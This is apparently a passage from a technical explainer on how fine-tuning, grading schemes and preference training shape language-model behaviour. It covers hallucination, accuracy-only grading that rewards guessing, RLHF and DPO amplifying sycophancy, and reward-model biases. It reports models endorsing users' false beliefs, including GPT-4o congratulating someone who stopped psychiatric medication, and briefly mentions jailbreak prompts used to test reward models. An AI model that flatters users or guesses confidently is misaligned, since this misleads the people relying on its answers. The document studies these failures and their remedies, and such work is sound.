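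This supports the advice not to teach new facts through fine-tuning, but it doesn't fully test Schulman's argument. None of the demonstrations included the answer "I don't know", so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had learned to guess when it might have declined to answer. Schulman was concerned about questions the model can't answer, whereas the most striking damage here was to its performance on questions it had been able to answer. Forgetting might explain that damage just as well as a habit of guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, includes a mathematical "forgetting law".

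Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the habit of guessing more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They proposed that a model can still lower its loss on examples it doesn't understand by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, and that it then gives the same kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four options for questions familiar to the model, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability between B and C. In another version, the answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly, and the model moved towards an even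 spread over all four options as new questions became less familiar.

Another experiment used trivia questions with three sets of demonstrations:

- **Correct answers throughout.** The model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions.** The model increasingly said "I don't know" as questions became less familiar.
- **The same number of "I don't know" responses, assigned at random.** The model said "I don't know" about equally often, however familiar the question was.

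The random version resembles demonstrations from a person whose gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. Such demonstrations teach the model how often to abstain, but not when. To teach it when to abstain, developers have to test what the model knows and write "I don't know" responses for the questions it can't answer. They would need to repeat this for each new base model.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

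Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it doesn't need a list of what the model knows. Whether it discourages guessing depends on the scores. Kang and colleagues trained models with two scoring schemes, both of which gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty of L. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is greater than 0 only if

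p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The second scheme Kang and colleagues used amounts to a penalty of 1.5, so its threshold was 60%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

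Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an "I don't know" may score lower than a reasonable answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may reject a method that makes a model more honest if it also lowers the score.

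Training on checkable outcomes can create the same incentive to guess, and more directly. In the mathematics tasks for Olmo 3, for example, "I don't know" would earn 0, the same as a wrong answer. If one of eight answers to a problem is a lucky guess, training makes that guess more likely and any "I don't know" among the eight less likely.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of grading by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56. When the prompt said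 there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of the questions and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

They then ran SimpleQA on four leading models available in February 2026, with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations. With the method, each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The first two columns of the table are for questions that didn't mention scoring, and their error rates are derived from the scores that Kalai and colleagues report. The last column is for prompts with a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

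| Model | Correct, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check | Average score at a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed a third or more of each model's errors, but it also removed some correct answers, so accuracy fell for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the prompt stated the penalty and the score included it, all four models scored higher with the check.

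Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that existing benchmarks should state in each question how they score errors and abstentions. With this "open rubric", a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

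With an open rubric and no penalty, the model followed a different procedure, picking the better of its two answers and never abstaining. This also improved accuracy by one or two percentage points.

The study shows that accuracy scores can make a useful method look bad, but it doesn't establish how often developers have rejected such methods, or how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from grading rather than text prediction or demonstrations. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions even though most benchmarks reward guessing, so developers can already train against that incentive.

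Asking models to state their confidence is another way to measure uncertainty, but it doesn't measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0% confidence, and be perfectly calibrated. Open rubrics have a different weakness, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that abstains at the right times when it knows the penalty would still have to judge how much an error matters to the person asking.

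## What a reward model learns from preference judgments

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A chatbot can agree or correct the mistake. If judges choose agreement slightly more often than correction, strong enough preference training can produce a chatbot that agrees nearly every time.

### The score predicts a choice

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Each response y to an input x gets a score r(x, y), and the formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first response:

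P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]))

The loss is cross-entropy with only two possible outcomes, so it is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, the share of judges who prefer y₁. Solving for the scores gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = log [p/(1 − p)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. If 60% of judges prefer agreement to correction, agreement scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher. At 50% the scores are equal, and at 90% the difference is 2.2.

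Whether a response is true affects its score only by changing p. Suppose a quarter of the judges look up the claim about the wall and always choose the correction, while the rest choose agreement 80% of the time. Agreement then wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of comparisons, and its score is 0.405 higher than the correction's. If half of the judges looked up the claim, agreement would win only 40%, and its score would be 0.405 lower. Instructions to judges also affect the score by changing p. For example, OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

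The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The scores also have to fit all the comparisons at once. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula requires A to beat C at 3 to 1. People's choices may not follow this rule, in which case the scores can only be a compromise between them.

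### How training amplifies a preference

The next step trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. Let π₀(y|x) be the starting model's probability for a response and π(y|x) the tuned model's. Training tries to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes the penalty for moving away smaller. The ideal optimum is

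π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this by solving the formula for r and putting the result back into the objective, which becomes

(1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π‖π*)

Training can't change the first term, so the best the model can do is to bring the KL down to 0 by matching π*.

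In the running example, the starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. Judges prefer agreement 60 to 40, a ratio of exp(0.405) = 1.5, so training multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power β. The table also covers a starting model that rarely agrees and judges who prefer correction.

| β | Judges prefer agreement 60–40, start at 20% | Judges prefer agreement 60–40, start at 1% | Judges prefer correction 60–40, start at 20% |
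|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% | 0.4% |

If 60% of a group of writers agreed with the user, a model that imitated them would agree 60% of the time. A preference-trained model exceeds 60% once β passes about 4.4. As β grows further, the model comes closer to always giving the highest-scoring response, even if judges only slightly prefer it, and its responses become less varied. The same process is useful when judges prefer the correction, because a 60–40 majority is then enough to remove almost all of the false agreement.

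### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same ideal optimum in one step. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for π* and solve it for the score. The difference between two scores is then

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = (1/β) × (log [π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − log [π(y₀|x)/π₀(y₀|x)])

Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the language model and its starting point, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on the comparisons directly. (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation with β inverted, so there a larger β means less pressure.)

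The loss is lowest when the right-hand side equals the log-odds of the judges' choice. At a β of 5, the odds of agreeing must then rise by a factor of 1.5⁵ = 7.6, from 0.25 to 1.9, which is a probability of 65%, the same as before. The model therefore still learns the judges' preference for agreement without a reward model.

The two methods can give different results in practice. A reward model can score new responses that the language model writes during training, while standard DPO learns from recorded pairs, which cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as or better than existing methods, but they left open how it compares with an explicit reward model on inputs unlike the training data.

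### Pooling judges who want different things

A comparison records which response a judge preferred, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of judges consider response A one point better than response B on some scale of value, and 40% consider B ten points better. On average, B is worth 3.4 points more. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so its learned score is 0.405 higher than B's.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its users' feedback. Most of the users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users a little but harms low-income students a lot.

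With more than two responses, the result depends on how each one does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another response. (Their proof adds a small penalty for extreme scores, which would otherwise be infinite when judges are unanimous.) Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

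| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda voting that preference training inherits. Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. (The comparison with voting isn't exact, because an election has a fixed list of candidates and a language model can write endless new responses.)

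Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that learned scores do rank responses by average value if judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Ordinary random errors can meet these conditions. The grant example doesn't, because opinions differ far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Average value isn't always a better target, since it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences.

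One proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that judges disagree or apply different standards. This model was tested on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which judges chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model cannot identify which standard a judge used.

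The test used "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one. The last column of the table shows how often each reward model agreed with judges about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
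| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the same range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range instead of a single score nearly halved the problem but reduced agreement with judges by two percentage points. It also penalises any response that divides judges, including some good ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing responses and didn't train a chatbot with the new scores.

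### Whether judges really prefer agreement

Sycophancy means endorsing a user's false belief, whether stated or implied. The usual explanation is that judges reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. The researchers described how the two responses in each pair differed on features such as truthfulness, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature predicted the judge's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Judges also favoured truthful responses, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

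Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from people in five countries. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a separate check, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.

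| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Share of untied pairs won by the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In two of the datasets, untied pairs split close to 60–40, as in the running example, but much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made valid factual claims, preferred responses were more agreeable by about 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment.

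Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't show a general preference for flattery. But a reward model could still learn to favor agreement from examples where the user's claim is valid, then apply that preference to false claims. The researchers suggest recruiting more representative judges and rebalancing the data so that responses that agree with the user aren't preferred too often when the user needs correcting. Rebalancing requires someone to decide which users are wrong, and the researchers didn't train any models to test whether it works.

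### When training increases sycophancy

An average over a whole dataset can hide prompts on which the reward favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens on a single prompt. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. At the ideal optimum, training changes the share of agreeing responses by

Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses. It is positive if agreeing responses tend to have the larger values of exp(β r). In the running example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.08 and Z is 1.1, so agreement rises by 7 percentage points, from 20% to 27%.

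For small β, the change is approximately

β × a(1 − a) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses)

where a is the share of the starting model's responses that agree. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief, a(1 − a) is close to 0 and training has little effect at first. This is why the model that started at 1% changed so slowly.

Average scores can mislead when β is large, because exp(β r) gives much more weight to the highest-scoring responses. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% are excellent and score 3. Agreeing responses have the higher average, and agreement rises from 20% to 36% at β = 1. But it falls to 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3, as the excellent corrections gain weight. If a few agreeing responses had the very high scores instead, agreement could increase at large β even if corrections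 scored higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's opinion to trivia questions. One prompt asked whether muscle can turn into fat, then added "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

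Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, and agreement did on roughly 30–40%. Style may also have affected the scores, because the instructions to agree produced more encouraging responses and the study didn't control for length or tone. One example prompt is about the model's favourite colour, a question with no factual answer. Commercial reward models are often much larger, so the percentage may not apply to them.

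The next test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the one with the highest reward model score is returned. Larger values of N made the output more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The theory predicts this, although the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the responses. The test is still informative because a different language model wrote the responses, without instructions to agree or correct.

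Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, can amplify even a tiny preference. If the reward model scores every response that agrees with a user's mistake slightly higher than every correction, the output agrees unless all N responses are corrections. When the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the probability that the output agrees is 1 − 0.8ᴺ, or 59% for four responses and 97% for sixteen. These probabilities would be the same if judges had preferred agreement by only 51 to 49.

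Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the running example, this penalty is 0.405, which cancels the judges' preference and keeps agreement at the starting model's 20% for any β. The penalty therefore doesn't remove the sycophancy that the model had before training.

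It also requires software that can detect agreement during training and determine whether the user is wrong. Penalising agreement with correct beliefs would teach the model to contradict people who are right, and strong training pressure may produce wording that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

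### The GPT-4o update

The best-known public failure happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users reported that the updated model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

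In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't tested adequately for sycophancy before release and had dismissed its own testers' concerns.

The formulas above show how this could happen. If the main reward scores correction 0.3 higher and the new reward scores agreement 0.7 higher, their sum favours agreement by 0.4, about the same as in the running example. OpenAI's account is consistent with the theory, but we can't use it as a test because OpenAI hasn't published the actual values.

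Users who give thumbs-up ratings are rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. An independent judge might not share the belief, but would cost more than users' ratings and might know less about what the user needed.

Sycophancy also depends on what a finished model is told about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the person asking, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Developers could withhold profiles when the user needs to be corrected, but the model would lose information that might help it answer. The profiles and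 questions were artificial, so these numbers don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in real use.

### Biases that judges don't share

Besides reproducing judges' preferences, a real reward model can learn to favor features that judges don't, because its data and capacity are limited. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by comparing reward models with people on the same pairs of responses. They examined length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 responses to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was taken as the human preference.

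Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, then scored the same pairs. The comparison with people separates two kinds of bias:

- **List formatting** was mostly an inherited preference. The reward models favoured the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people favoured it about as often.
- **Jargon and vagueness** were mostly added. The reward models favoured both far more than people did, and disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.
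- **Sycophancy** looked inherited overall, because the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or slightly less. But they disagreed with people on about 41% of individual pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The added biases may come from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, judges preferred it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany expertise, so a reward model could learn to reward jargon when judges were rewarding expertise.

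Part of the difference may come from how the test counts preferences. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference exactly would score a response only 0.18 higher for using jargon. But if two responses were otherwise identical, the one with jargon would win every time, so the test would record a preference of 100%. Strong optimisation during training has a similar effect, so even a small added bias can matter.

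To correct these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated version of the feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

Correction increased disagreement with people where the reward models hadn't favoured the feature more than people did. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The increase for sycophancy isn't necessarily bad, because people chose the flattering version about half the time, and a reward model that matched them perfectly would keep whatever bias they have. People's choices can be used to correct a bias the reward model added, but correcting one it inherited from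 them means departing from those choices, which requires some other standard.

### Replacing the judges with a model

A language model can act as the judge instead, but it has its own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

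The written instructions a model judge follows can also favour agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude Opus to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, using a model judge that followed such criteria. For each of 20 qualities, they trained one copy with criteria that rewarded the quality and another with criteria that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and those rewarded for the opposites 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under neutral criteria. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points, and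 was still growing when training ended.

These effects are modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 qualities picked at random, some criteria increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers can therefore lower this risk by checking how a set of criteria treats false claims before training on it, though they need claims already known to be false.

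## One recorded answer where many are valid

Training data usually contains one response to each prompt, or one winner from each pair, though a prompt may have a huge number of valid answers. A model that has learned only from correct answers can still disappoint people if it gives nearly the same one every time. How much this matters depends on what they want from the model.

### Three aims

Suppose a prompt has five valid answers, which people give 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. A developer might want a model to give any valid answer, to give each one as often as people do, or to give all five when asked repeatedly. The table compares four models that always give a valid answer.

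| What the model does | Matches people's proportions | Different answers in ten responses, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | No | 1 |
| Gives each answer as often as people do | Yes | 3.8 |
| Gives each answer 20% of the time | No | 4.5 |
| Works through the five answers in turn | No | 5 |

Someone who needs the French sentence "Il fait un froid de canard" in English wants one good translation, such as "It's freezing" or "It's bitterly cold", and won't mind if everyone else gets the same one. Knowing all the valid translations matters more to a teacher who is marking students' work and has to give credit for any of them.

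Any complete proof of a theorem is a valid answer. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad has a vast number of correct solutions, if only because of differences in wording and punctuation, and any of them can earn full marks. Variety is useful when the model may fail, because ten different attempts may include one that works, while ten that follow the same faulty approach will all fail.

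One good short story may satisfy one reader, but not a reader who asks for a second story and gets the same plot, or a magazine that receives that plot from a hundred contributors. Covering the range of valid answers therefore matters much more for stories. The goal is rarely to give each kind of answer as often as people do, since that would reproduce their clichés, but doing so is essential for simulating a survey.

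### What a single recorded answer teaches

Suppose a dataset gives "It's freezing" as the translation of the French sentence. If the translator was competent, that answer is valid, but it doesn't show whether "It's bitterly cold" is also valid, or how often translators would choose it. Training still makes "It's bitterly cold" less likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "It's freezing" 50%, "It's bitterly cold" 40% and the mistranslation "It's a duck's cold" 10%. If the model has one adjustable score for each answer, a cross-entropy training step lowers the score of each unrecorded answer in proportion to its probability. The score of "It's bitterly cold", a good alternative, therefore falls four times as much as that of the mistranslation.

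This evens out over many examples, because other translators choose "It's bitterly cold" in similar contexts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested how well models learn such variety. It measured the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible response, Σ p². For the five answers above, this is 0.285. Dividing the model's value by people's gives a ratio that is 1 if both are equally varied and above 1 if the model is less varied.

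They fine-tuned four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three large opinion surveys, where each example was one respondent's answer to one question. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Small amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that had started closest to 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before falling back.

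On programming problems, two of the models were more varied than people's accepted solutions before fine-tuning, and two were less varied. Fine-tuning on those solutions moved all four towards people's level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of people's responses and q is the model's. If the KL is 0.01, the difference can't exceed 0.1, so a model that closely fits people's responses can't be much less varied than those responses.

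These results are about matching the proportion of people who give each answer. A few thousand examples can cover the short list of options in a survey question, but no dataset contains more than a tiny part of the valid responses to a request for a story.

### Learning what counts as correct

If any valid answer will do, training a model to match the people who wrote the demonstrations makes the task harder than necessary. Joshi, Li and colleagues assume that the true standard of correctness is one of a limited set of possible standards, and they assume nothing about how the writer chooses among correct answers. They argue that it may be easier to describe what makes a proof correct than how particular students write proofs.

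They show that maximum likelihood, the objective used in cross-entropy training, can fail under this assumption. In their simplest example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. The true standard accepts only 0, so every demonstration is 0, but the demonstrations also fit a second standard that accepts both answers. A model that may use any mixture of answers allowed by either standard could answer 1 to every new question without increasing its training loss. If nearly all test questions are new, its accuracy can be close to zero, however many demonstrations it has seen.

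A real network would probably answer 0, because it uses the same parameters for old and new questions.

Restricting the model doesn't necessarily prevent such failures. Suppose it must pick one of two standards and give equal probability to every answer that standard accepts. For some question, one standard accepts 10 answers and the other accepts 11. They share only one answer, which the writer always gives. Maximum likelihood picks the standard with 10 answers, because it gives the writer's answer a probability of 10% instead of about 9%. If the other standard is the true one, the model is right only 10% of the time, although it could have been right every time by repeating the writer's answer.

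The proposed alternative looks for answers that are safe under many standards:

1. Give every standard a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the greatest total weight of standards that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstration and drop every standard that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining standard that rejects the answer chosen in step 2.

The method gets no feedback on whether its own answers were right, but if the demonstrations are always correct, it makes at most log₂ R mistakes, where R is the number of standards. Step 2 chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so step 4 can't add more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never exceeds R. The true standard is never dropped, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed R. With a million standards, the limit is 19 mistakes, compared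 with 999,999 for a simple majority vote among the remaining standards.

Joshi, Li and colleagues extend the method to writers who sometimes make mistakes. But it needs a separate weight for every standard, which isn't feasible if the standards are all the possible settings of a large neural network. It is also meant to give only one correct answer, so it may never give the others.

### How preference training narrows output

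Preference training multiplies each starting probability by exp(β r), so if judges gave all five valid answers the same score, their proportions wouldn't change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that judges don't do this, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They write the score as

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for the response, used as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the weight that judges give to typicality. (They also include a noise term that cancels out.) Since exp(β α log π₀) equals π₀ to the power αβ, the ideal optimum is

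π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β quality(x, y))

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all, so the tuned probabilities are the starting ones raised to the power 1 + αβ and rescaled. (Zhang and colleagues write 1 + α/β because their β is the inverse of the one used here.) With α = 0.5 and β = 4, the power is 3:

| Answer | Starting probability | Cubed | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
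| A | 0.40 | 0.0640 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0270 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0034 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The two most common answers rise from 70% to 95% of responses, and the average number of different answers in ten responses falls from 3.8 to 2.4. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 1/3 to whole answers, but it doesn't improve accuracy here because all five answers are right.

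To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that were rated equally correct in HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The more typical response in a pair tended to be rated more helpful. Their estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of its size. Typicality was measured per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 corresponds to a weight of 0.0057 in the formula. With β = 4, the power would then be 1.02, not 3.3. Some of the measured preference may also reflect quality, since the more typical of two equally correct responses may be clearer.

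A reward model may also score answers differently when people consider them equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models agreed with people's average ratings much less when the responses were similar in quality. Small differences are harder to rank, so some drop is expected, but preference training can amplify even a small error in the scores.

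A model's range of answers can narrow even when the reward is an automatic test that every valid answer passes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if training only maximises reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model that always gives one top-scoring response is optimal. When many responses tie for the top score, a model that varies among them earns no more reward than one that repeats a single response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that settle in this way on a few of many equally rewarded outcomes.

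A penalty should prevent this, because the optimum then removes invalid answers and keeps the proportions of the valid ones. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that strong optimisation pressure (a high β) can still cause narrowing if the model can't reach that optimum. Suppose the starting model gives an invalid answer 0.1% of the time and can avoid this only by giving answer A every time. At β = 1,000, doing so raises the average reward by 0.001 and adds a penalty of about 0.0009, so training favours the narrow model. At β = 100, the penalty is ten times as large and outweighs the gain, so the model keeps its variety.

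### How similar the outputs are

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. Software then converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

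When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses to a request came from about eight models on average. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues treat this as a reference for the scale, not as a fair comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs of responses from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a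 thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

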